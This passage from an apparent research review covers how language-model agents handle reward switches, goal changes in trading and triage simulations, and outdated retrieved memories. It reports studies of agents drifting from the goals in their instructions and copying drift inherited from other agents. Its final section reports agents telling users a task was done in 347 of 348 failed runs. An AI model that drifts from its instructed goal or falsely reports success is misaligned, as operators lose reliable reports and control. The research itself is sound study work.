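In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a task in which several correct answers reverse at once. Each trial shows one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and the player answers "left" or "right". A correct answer pays $25 or $5, and a wrong one pays nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words flip without notice. Sessions have up to 320 trials in 10 to 16 blocks.

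After a flip, a player who relearns each word separately will get every word wrong once, while a player who infers from the first error that all the answers have flipped will get the next word right, even though that word hasn't come up since the flip. Zeng and Wang therefore measured accuracy on the first new word after the initial error, and counted a session as showing inference if that accuracy was significantly above chance.

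Both people and models got almost every first trial after a flip wrong, as expected if they had learned the old rule. In the sessions that showed inference, people then answered more than 90% of the next new words correctly, and models about 80%. But Zeng and Wang selected these sessions by accuracy on that same trial, so high figures were partly guaranteed. Averaged over sessions, the open models were right only 45% of the time. Since there are two possible answers, the other 55% still followed the old rule.

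Only 16.2% of the open models' sessions showed inference, although the share rose strongly with size across models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The criterion is strict, since a model needs at least ten correct answers in a session with twelve flips. A model that was right 70% of the time would pass only about a quarter of such sessions. Across 27 sessions, proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed more often than the open ones, and people passed more often still across 41 sessions. The human figure has its own selection problem, because Zeng and Wang excluded the 17 of 58 participants whose overall accuracy was below 80%, whereas models only had to beat chance on the trials just before each flip.

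Zeng and Wang also never showed the open models their own mistakes. After each trial, they added the correct answer and its reward to the prompt, whatever the model had chosen. The first trial after a flip therefore gave the model a rewarded example of the new rule, whereas a real agent still following the old rule would have seen it fail. A model could pass without using the rewards at all, so the test measures how readily a model follows one new example over a long list of old ones. The task may be harder for real agents, since language models seem to learn less from failures than from successes.

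Zeng and Wang then fine-tuned the open models on generated sessions with different nonsense words. The share of sessions that showed inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the key trial rose from 45% to 77%. This is good evidence that training on reversals helps a model stop following an old rule. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format, which the researchers could have checked by fine-tuning on sessions without flips. The models may also have learned when flips occur, because the training and test blocks were the same length.

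A second kind of training omitted answer prediction and only shaped the model's internal activity, so that the difference between the two rules looked similar for every word. This raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%. The original models may have had trouble partly because they represented each word's answer separately, without a shared signal for which rule applied.

### Learning from comparisons

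Human preferences often arrive as comparisons between two options, with no score for either. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, adapted the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to this kind of feedback. Their Decision Preference Pretrained Transformer never sees a reward. In one version, its context has the form

$$D = \{\xi, \xi', y\},$$

where ξ and ξ′ are two trajectories and y indicates the better one. In Dark Room, these could be a walk to the left corner, a walk to the right corner and a label in favour of the left. Another version compares single actions. As before, the training target is the best action in the task. The context shows the losing walk as fully as the winning one, so the model can't do well by copying whatever it reads.

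Dong and colleagues report that, in bandits, navigation and robot control, models trained on comparisons performed about as well on unseen tasks as models trained with full rewards. They also developed training methods that don't require knowing the best actions. But they assume one hidden objective per context and draw test tasks from the training distribution, so they didn't test preferences that change within a context.

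Comparisons between runs might make a goal change easier to handle. In Dark Room, a missing reward in the left corner doesn't show where the goal has gone, whereas a new label that favours the right-hand walk over the left-hand one shows both that the goal has moved and that it is now on the right. This works only if the compared runs differ in the relevant way. If the agent has walked left ten times and the feedback compares two of those runs, the label reveals almost nothing.

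Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Their transformer reads N earlier choices by the same person and gives the probability that the person will prefer the second answer as

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\phi_l^{\top} U \phi_q\right).$$

Here $\phi_l$ describes how the two answers in comparison l differ, $z_l$ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose, and $\phi_q$ describes the new pair. Training sets the matrix U, and σ converts the result into a probability.

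Sun and colleagues note that a person's preferences can change over time, but the person in each of their prompts has fixed preferences. The formula uses an average that ignores order, so it would respond to a reversal as slowly as the bandit agent designed for no change. After 50 choices under the old preferences, it would take 50 under the new ones to bring the average back to zero.

Their main theorem concerns a different problem. For some people, the model's predictions stay wrong no matter how many choices it reads. Suppose $\phi$ is always +1 or −1, and two people have preferences of strength 1 and 4. The average of $z_l\phi_l$ approaches 0.46 for the first person and 0.96 for the second, so it only roughly doubles while the strength quadruples. If U is right for the first person, the model predicts that the second will choose their favourite answer 89% of the time, but the true figure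 is 98%.

Sun and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of yes-or-no comparisons, but their proof covers only a single-layer transformer of a restricted form. Ordinary logistic regression could recover both strengths from enough of the same choices, and a larger transformer might too. To address the problem, they add the time each person took to choose, which indicates how strong the preference was but not whether the person still holds it.

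### A goal change written into the instructions

With language model agents, the operator can describe the change in words. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents then act on it. They were studying goal drift, in which an agent moves away from the goal in its instructions. Each agent managed a stock portfolio for a fictional fund, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) set the goal of minimising carbon emissions. But the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion. The fast-growing stocks all had high emissions, so no purchase could serve both goals.

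The agent knew in advance what would change and on what condition, but it wasn't told when the condition was met. It had to look up the fund's size with a tool at every step. The agent therefore still had to detect the change, but doing so was easy.

The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, or about 2,900 to 91,000 tokens on average. Arike and colleagues resampled it until at least 95% of the portfolio was in high-emission stocks, so that every agent had a consistent record of the old behaviour. Ten more steps then counted towards two scores:

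$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

In these formulas, φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in low-emission stocks, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in high-emission stocks. The subscript e marks the test, and b marks a baseline run that had the emissions goal from the start. If the agent under test invests 60% of its budget in low-emission stocks and the baseline agent invests 80%, the agent under test scores 0.2 for actions. An agent that buys low-emission stocks but never sells its old high-emission ones can score zero for actions and still score high for inaction.

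Longer profit phases led to more drift in all four models, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs and drifted only a little through inaction. Half of those runs also included messages that pushed for profit.

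The agents drifted much less when their goal never changed and they only had to resist such messages, provided that the system prompt stated the goal emphatically. Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent with a fixed goal can stay on course by repeating its earlier responses, but must respond differently after a goal switch. If so, good behaviour on a long task with one goal may depend partly on a habit that makes it harder for the agent to adapt when the goal changes.

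Two tests of this explanation altered the record of the profit phase. The first replaced it with one long message that repeated a single token. Agents then drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions isn't the main cause. The second kept the messages the agent had received but replaced all its earlier responses with the same kind of random text. Drift rose with the number of these responses, and the effect tended to be largest in the models that had drifted most before. This supports the copying explanation, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Random text also makes an agent fail by disrupting its use of tools, which is different from competently pursuing an old goal.

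### Drift inherited from another agent

Arike and colleagues also had models continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and Sonnet's action score rose above zero for the first time when it continued a record by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and the two models' scores still differed widely.

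Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this effect in newer models, with experiments that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. They reversed the order of the goals, so that the agent minimised emissions first and then maximised profit. Their score describes the portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

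It is 0 when all the money is in stocks that fit the system prompt's goal and 1 when all of it is in other stocks.

After 32 steps of minimising emissions, the newer models all detected the change of goal, and all but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with low drift. Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini run the first phase and the ten steps after the switch, during which it tends to keep following the old goal. A newer model took over for ten more steps. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons at length before it acts, consistently returned to zero drift; when it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

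In another experiment, the agents' goal was profit throughout, but messages pushed them towards lower emissions. Over 30 steps, the newer models showed essentially no drift. But Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept buying low-emission stocks and drifted further when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Models that reason before acting did better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The instructions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the new agent inherited. All the agents continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another run might have affected them more or less.

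The models also inherited a portfolio. After the 32-step phase, most invested new money in profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. One Qwen3-235B agent correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and named two old holdings as "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

Menon and colleagues repeated the tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorts a queue of patients. Its instructions are to put the most urgent cases first and then, from a stated time, insured patients first. Drift is the number of ordering mistakes in the queue as a share of all possible ones. Inherited drift was much weaker here, and after a goal switch only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.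 Turnover may also matter, because patients leave the queue at most steps, so old decisions about them no longer affect it, whereas a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

Both studies compare what agents say about their goals with what they do. In the tests by Arike and colleagues, the goal a model stated at the end was a good guide to how much it had drifted. However, several newer models stated the right goal but kept the old stocks, which is another reason to score agents by their actions.

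### Changing the instructions midway

Menon and colleagues tested a goal change that the original instructions didn't mention. They had each model maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited its system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. No new message marked the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit.

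Editing the prompt makes it look to the agent as if its instructions had always been to minimise emissions and it had ignored them for 15 steps. The thinking version of Claude responded, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and sold its high-emission stocks. Another agent might infer from the same history that nobody enforces the instructions, or might not notice the conflict.

In a separate test, the agent started with no history. The system prompt asked for profit, a user message immediately after it asked for low emissions, and the agent then traded for ten steps. The table shows these results alongside those from the other tests. An agent that always followed its system prompt would pursue profit in the first column and low emissions in the second.

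| Model | System prompt says profit, user says emissions | Prompt edited from profit to emissions after 15 steps | Consistent recovery from GPT-4o-mini's goal-switch record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Profit in every run | Emissions | After 16 and 32 steps |
| GPT-5-mini | Profit in every run | Emissions | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Profit more often than the models below | Profit | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually emissions | Emissions | No |
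| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually emissions | Emissions | After 16 steps only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usually emissions | Profit | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Profit more often than the standard version | Mostly emissions | No |

In everyday use, the person who made a request often changes it partway through the work. These tests only approximate that, because the edited prompt removes the old request and the contradictory message arrives before any work has begun. In a direct test, a user would ask for profit, let the agent trade for 15 steps, and then ask for low emissions. It would then be clear which request had more authority, and the old request would stay in the context along with the work it led to. The standard version of Claude would be especially interesting to test, because it followed the latest message when there was no history but kept to the old goal after pursuing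 it for 15 steps.

### Why agents persist

Announcing a change largely removes the need to detect it, but the agent's old behaviour stays in the context. The two kinds of test therefore help to separate possible reasons why an agent persists in that behaviour.

Agents may keep following the old rule out of reasonable caution, since a single bad outcome could be noise. This could explain some of the old-rule answers that Zeng and Wang's models gave after one contrary example. The explanation is less convincing later in a session, because by the tenth block a model has been through nine complete reversals and no noise. Zeng and Wang pooled the blocks, so their results don't show whether the models got faster at switching. This kind of caution also can't explain why an agent that has written down its new goal still holds the old stocks.

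Two models kept pursuing profit even when the edited prompt no longer contained the first instruction. When both instructions were present, Claude and Gemini usually followed the later one. Both results are evidence against the explanation that agents favor the first instruction they receive.

Uncertainty about which instruction has authority doesn't explain the pattern well either. When a user contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B gave the prompt more weight than Gemini did, yet Gemini adopted the edited goal and Qwen3-235B didn't. Menon and colleagues conclude that how much weight a model gives the system prompt is a poor predictor of whether it resists drift. However, Qwen3-235B ended up pursuing profit in both tests and Gemini low emissions, so each might simply have favoured that goal. This is unlikely for Qwen3-235B, which drifted towards low emissions when it inherited a record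 of low-emission purchases. It is harder to rule out for Gemini without repeating both tests with the goals swapped.

Ambiguity about what the goal requires is a better-supported explanation. Menon and colleagues compared a system prompt with a longer version stating that the agent's budget included its existing investments. GPT-5-mini didn't fully recover from inherited drift with the shorter prompt but consistently did with the longer one. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Some apparent attachment to an old goal is therefore uncertainty about whether to undo old decisions, but the clearer prompt did little to reduce the apparent attachment in most models.

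Copying fits more of the results than the other explanations. It explains the greater drift after longer first phases, the effect of meaningless responses and the drift that otherwise reliable models picked up from GPT-4o-mini. It also fits the finding that language models repeat earlier attempts from their prompts even when flipped rewards mark them as bad. But none of the trading experiments fully separates the effect of the old text from the effect of the old portfolio. An evaluator could separate them by giving one copy of a model both the portfolio and the record of how another agent built it, and a second copy only the portfolio. If the second copy sold the old stocks and the first didn't, the record would be responsible.

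## Agents with stored memories: when retrieved experience is out of date

In the trading experiments, the new agent read the whole record of the old behaviour. An agent that works for months can't do this, because its history outgrows the prompt. Instead, it keeps its experience in a store outside the model and copies a few records into the prompt for each decision. After a reward switch, the rule that picks those records largely determines whether the prompt contains evidence from before the switch, after it, or both.

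### From writing a memory to deleting it

After each run in Dark Room, such an agent writes a record of its moves and its return. It indexes the record, usually by converting it into a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar records. Some agents also summarise several records in a sentence, such as "the goal is in the bottom left corner". When the agent next acts, it converts its current situation in the same way and retrieves the closest matches, which the model uses to choose an action. The agent occasionally deletes records it no longer needs.

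Suppose the store holds the ten successful walks to the left corner when the reward moves to the right. Retrieval by similarity brings back all ten, because the centre of the room looks the same under both rewards. Retrieval by return is worse, because the old walks have returns of 13 and the new failures have returns of 0, so it leaves out the records that show the change. Retrieval by recency brings up the failures, but after enough new runs it no longer brings up the old walks, and the agent has to search from scratch if the reward moves back to the left. Run and Ding argue that retrieval should depend on whether a record is valid under the current regime, which none of these rules checks.

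### A Decision Transformer with a memory

Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, combined similarity and return. Their agent cuts its past episodes into short pieces and looks up the pieces that began like its latest steps. It then ranks them by

$$s_{\text{ret}} = s_{\text{rel}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{u}},$$

where $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the similarity and $s_{\text{u}}$ is the return of the episode that the piece came from. Both run from 0 to 1, and α sets how much the return counts.

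On 20 unseen goals in each of three sizes of Dark Room, this agent earned more reward than Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer by the end of 40 episodes. Its context held only 50 steps, while theirs held two whole episodes. An ordinary Decision Transformer didn't improve from episode to episode, so this agent's improvement must have come from its memory. In robot tasks and video games that were new to the agents, no method improved with experience.

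The memory started empty in every test and the goal never changed, so these results don't show how the agent treats records from before a goal change. But we can calculate how it would rank them in the opening case, with α = 1. At the start of a run, an old walk to the left would score 1 + 1 = 2, and a failed walk from after the switch would score 1 + 0 = 1. Even a similar run in which the agent finds the right corner and earns 5 would score only 1 + 5/13 ≈ 1.4. The old walks would therefore stay at the top of the ranking until the agent has new runs that are just as good.

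The agent also clears its ordinary context at the start of each episode, so it can learn of earlier failures only by retrieving them. It could walk left in every episode and notice the missing reward on the eighth step. After that, its latest steps no longer exactly match the old walks, so it might retrieve other records.

Training probably makes this worse. The ranking favoured pieces from the same task as the current one, which did little to teach the model that a retrieved piece can be wrong. Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much such agents learn from their context and how much they copy. They also suggest filling the memory with demonstrations in advance. Using demonstrations that led to a goal that had since moved would directly test whether the agent imitates out-of-date experience.

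### Averaging returns from before and after a switch

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use the memory to calculate values instead of showing it to the model. Their method, JitRL, stores a triplet for every step, consisting of the state, the action and the discounted return that followed. To make a decision, it retrieves the ten or so most similar states. The average return over all of them is $\hat V(s)$, and the average over those where the agent took action a is $\hat Q(s,a)$. The difference is the estimated advantage, $\hat A(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)$. JitRL then adjusts the language model's raw score for each action, $z(s,a)$:

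$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\frac{\hat A(s,a)}{\max_{a'}|\hat A(s,a')|}$$

The agent's weights never change. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the agent attempted each task five times and succeeded in 47.0% of attempts, compared with 41.4% for an agent whose prompt included transcripts of its past attempts.

Li and colleagues didn't test a reward switch, and their proof that the estimates converge assumes that all returns come from the same reward. We therefore use a hypothetical calculation. Suppose the memory holds 40 pulls of arm A that averaged 0.9 and 10 pulls of arm B that averaged 0.1. The arms then swap, and the agent keeps choosing A four times out of five. All the records match the current state equally well, so we assume that the ten that the agent retrieves are representative.

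| New pulls since the swap | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B | Scaled advantage of A | Scaled advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.25 | −1 |
| 25 | 0.63 | 0.37 | +0.25 | −1 |
| 45 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.25 | −1 |
| 55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.25 | +1 |

The estimates cross after 50 new pulls, so JitRL takes as long to recover as the bandit agent that assumed no change. Its scaling step also keeps the preference for A at full strength until then, because dividing by the largest advantage makes a lead of 0.04 count as much as a lead of 0.8. In practice, a sample of ten records is noisy, so some decisions would favour B early, which should shorten the delay.

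Outdated records of failure can do as much harm as outdated records of success, and the agent might recover faster if it had never tried B. To encourage exploration, JitRL sometimes gives an above-average value to an action that is missing from the retrieved records. It did this with a probability of 65% in text games and 5% on websites. With the text-game setting, an agent whose memory contains only A would often be pushed towards B. If its memory also contains ten old failures of B, they count against B every time.

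A reward change can also corrupt new records. In JitRL, a language model scores the steps of each finished episode, and these scores become the stored returns. Unless someone gives that model the new goal, it will keep rewarding the old behaviour. The triplets also contain no dates or separate rewards, so an operator can't recompute the returns from them alone.

Records from a different goal can still help, though. With only memories of other tasks, JitRL succeeded in 37.0% of shopping tasks, compared with 23.4% for the same model without memory. Those memories presumably helped because the website worked the same way for every task, just as the old runs in Dark Room still show how to move.

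### How closely agents follow retrieved examples

Most language-model agents put retrieved memories directly into the prompt. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. They found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, which they call experience-following.

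Retrieving a past output helps the agent if that output is correct. Otherwise, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may then store its new attempt, which passes the mistake on to later tasks. To measure this, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones and left retrieval unchanged. The agent immediately did better than it had with its original outputs, and when it had been storing every attempt, the difference grew over time.

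The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully under different rules for which records to keep. The deletion rule removes a record if the agent has retrieved it several times and the results were poor on average.

| What the agent keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
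| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Deleting stored records helped all three agents when results were judged reliably, but it hurt two of them when a language model was the judge. After a reward switch, a judge that still applies the old standard would keep the outdated records and delete the useful ones.

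Even a perfect judge would be slow to delete a record with a long history of success, because the deletion rule averages over every past use. Averaging over only recent uses would fix this. Xiong and colleagues also tested a shift in tasks over time by sorting them into three groups and presenting the groups in turn. Performance held up well, but the right answer to each task never changed, so the old records were at worst irrelevant.

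Much of the benefit of deletion has been traced to removing records that resembled the task but that the agent did not follow closely. Stale imitation is almost the opposite problem, because the agent follows an outdated record too closely.

### When experience is worse than none

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's past successes can make it perform worse than an agent with no experience. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions. In one service, for example, priority 1 is the highest priority in the first version and the lowest in the second. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task, either on the same version or, without being told, on the other. A comparison agent had no earlier task.

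This is close to the paired-context protocol and to filling a memory with runs from the wrong regime, but the change affects what an action does and does not change the goal. The services also accept an outdated request with the same reply as a correct one, so the agent gets no sign of failure unless it looks up the result, whereas after a reward switch it would see its rewards fall.

When the documentation didn't explain what the values meant, the six models succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Experience also made them less likely to check the documentation. When the documentation was complete and a change altered only the meaning of a number, agents without experience searched the documentation first in 70% of runs. Agents that had the earlier task in their conversation and no added instruction to look things up did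 so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid.

Success after a change fell as agents gained experience. With complete documentation, it was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. This is the context inertia that Run and Ding describe, although ruling out an effect of longer prompts would require a test with unrelated tasks of the same length.

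Xu and colleagues also replaced the agents' own first task with a version the researchers wrote. When that version ended with a check of the result, the agents copied the check, and success after a change rose from 46% to 88%. Evaluators who write the old evidence by hand could therefore badly underestimate how much agents imitate out-of-date experience.

### Benchmarks of outdated memories

Agents fared better in a benchmark where each change made only part of their memory outdated. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, with 26 unannounced changes to features such as rules, file locations and permissions. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 81.1 out of 100 with its memory and 25.9 when the researchers cleared the memory after every task. On the tasks where a change first took effect, it averaged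 50.4 with its memory. These are different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but outdated memories seem to have cancelled out only part of the benefit of valid ones. The applications' replies also revealed the changes, unlike those of the services Xu and colleagues built.

Huang and colleagues then checked the agents' notes. After the first affected task, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.6% of the new information. In 487 cases where an agent's notes had been right before the change, the notes contained 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The notes kept about 90% of the information that was still valid. Agents in this benchmark thus rarely forget too much, but they are slow to replace outdated information. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because some tasks didn't reveal the new information.

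Changes in a user's life can be harder to notice. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for a commuting plan, retrieval by similarity finds the cycling memory but not the message about the leg, which doesn't mention commuting. The benchmark has 400 such conflicts, with three questions about each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another wrongly assumes that it does, and the last requires the agent to act on the new situation without a hint. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

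Some of these errors may be reasonable caution. In one example, a user who lives in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, though a holiday would also explain it. Chao and colleagues also tested models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that are no longer the strongest available. But they report that systems often retrieved the new evidence and then failed to act on it, which better retrieval wouldn't fix.

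Preference changes should be easier to handle when the user states them openly. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes cases with an older and a newer preference in memory, and its scoring rules require the assistant to follow the newer one. It is the closest of these benchmarks to a reward switch, because the change is in what the user wants.

### Summaries that outlive the reward

Storing written summaries instead of past attempts gives an agent less to copy, and in the relabelling experiments it greatly reduced literal repetition. Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared ways of storing experience. When the earlier task stayed in the conversation, the success rate was 53 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with valid experience. The gap was 20 to 30 points when the agent relied on notes or saved scripts. Agents with notes also searched the documentation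 more often.

However, between 60% and 73% of the memory files still recorded the outdated field or value. In Dark Room, the note "the goal is in the bottom left corner" was true when the agent wrote it, but it doesn't include a date, a reward or any indication that the goal could move. An operator can recompute the return of a stored run under the new reward, but can't correct this note that way.

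A summary may be easier to override than the full record, because it reduces ten successful runs to one sentence. A single new note about the right corner then competes with one old note instead of ten demonstrations. This works only if the agent can tell which note is newer. A better note would be "the bottom left corner gave a reward in runs 1 to 10, last checked in run 10", because it stays true after the switch and shows the agent what to check.

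### Which remedies work

Xu and colleagues tested several remedies on the same kinds of task. In most tests, the old experience was in the conversation. The table shows success after a change.

| What the researchers added | Complete documentation | Documentation without the meaning of values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version numbers and a dated update notice | 50% | Not reported |
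| An instruction beside the request to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Recording the version in a memory file, with no other measure, reduced the drop in score after a change only from 27 to 20 points, so there is little reason to expect that dating each record would be enough. Checking stored experience before using it worked very well when the documentation contained the answer, but hardly at all otherwise. Checking it after use worked in both cases, but took more than twice as many model calls as a task where the experience was still valid.

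The instruction's position also mattered. Placing the instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt lowered success to 29%. The agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones, when they already had a successful call to copy.

After a reward switch, an agent can check the result of its action by looking at the reward. This is easy if the reward arrives soon after the action, although a missing reward doesn't show where the goal is now.

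Replacing outdated entries is an obvious remedy, but Huang and colleagues measured how often agents do it, not how much it helps. Chao and colleagues propose a prototype that looks for affected memories whenever new information arrives, so that news of the broken leg would also update the cycling entry. If the change is temporary, replacement discards information that would be useful again later, such as the cycling memory once the leg heals.

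Separate stores for each regime would avoid this. The agent would set aside its memories of the ten walks to the left corner and retrieve them if the left corner started to give reward again. In the earlier bandit example with ten arms, going straight to the correct arm saved 3.2 units of reward at every change. The agent would have to recognise which regime it was in, though, and the studies above don't test whether language models can do this. Keeping the old records also lets the agent answer questions about the past. The scoring rules in *PACMI* (2026) likewise count an outdated memory as an error only if the agent presents it as current.

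### From benchmarks to deployed agents

These scores come from benchmarks and simulated services, so they don't show how often deployed assistants act on outdated memories. However, Xu and colleagues found that the conditions for such failures exist in real products. In the to-do app Todoist, for instance, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces that agents can use, and priority 4 is the highest in others. An agent that switched interfaces could make the same mistake as in their experiments.

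Ordinary activity logs might not reveal that an agent acted on an outdated memory. With complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs, so a log of their own reports would miss nearly every failure. A useful log would also record the actual result, the memories the agent retrieved and when it wrote them. Even then, an operator would have to rerun the task without the old memory to find out whether that memory caused the outdated action.
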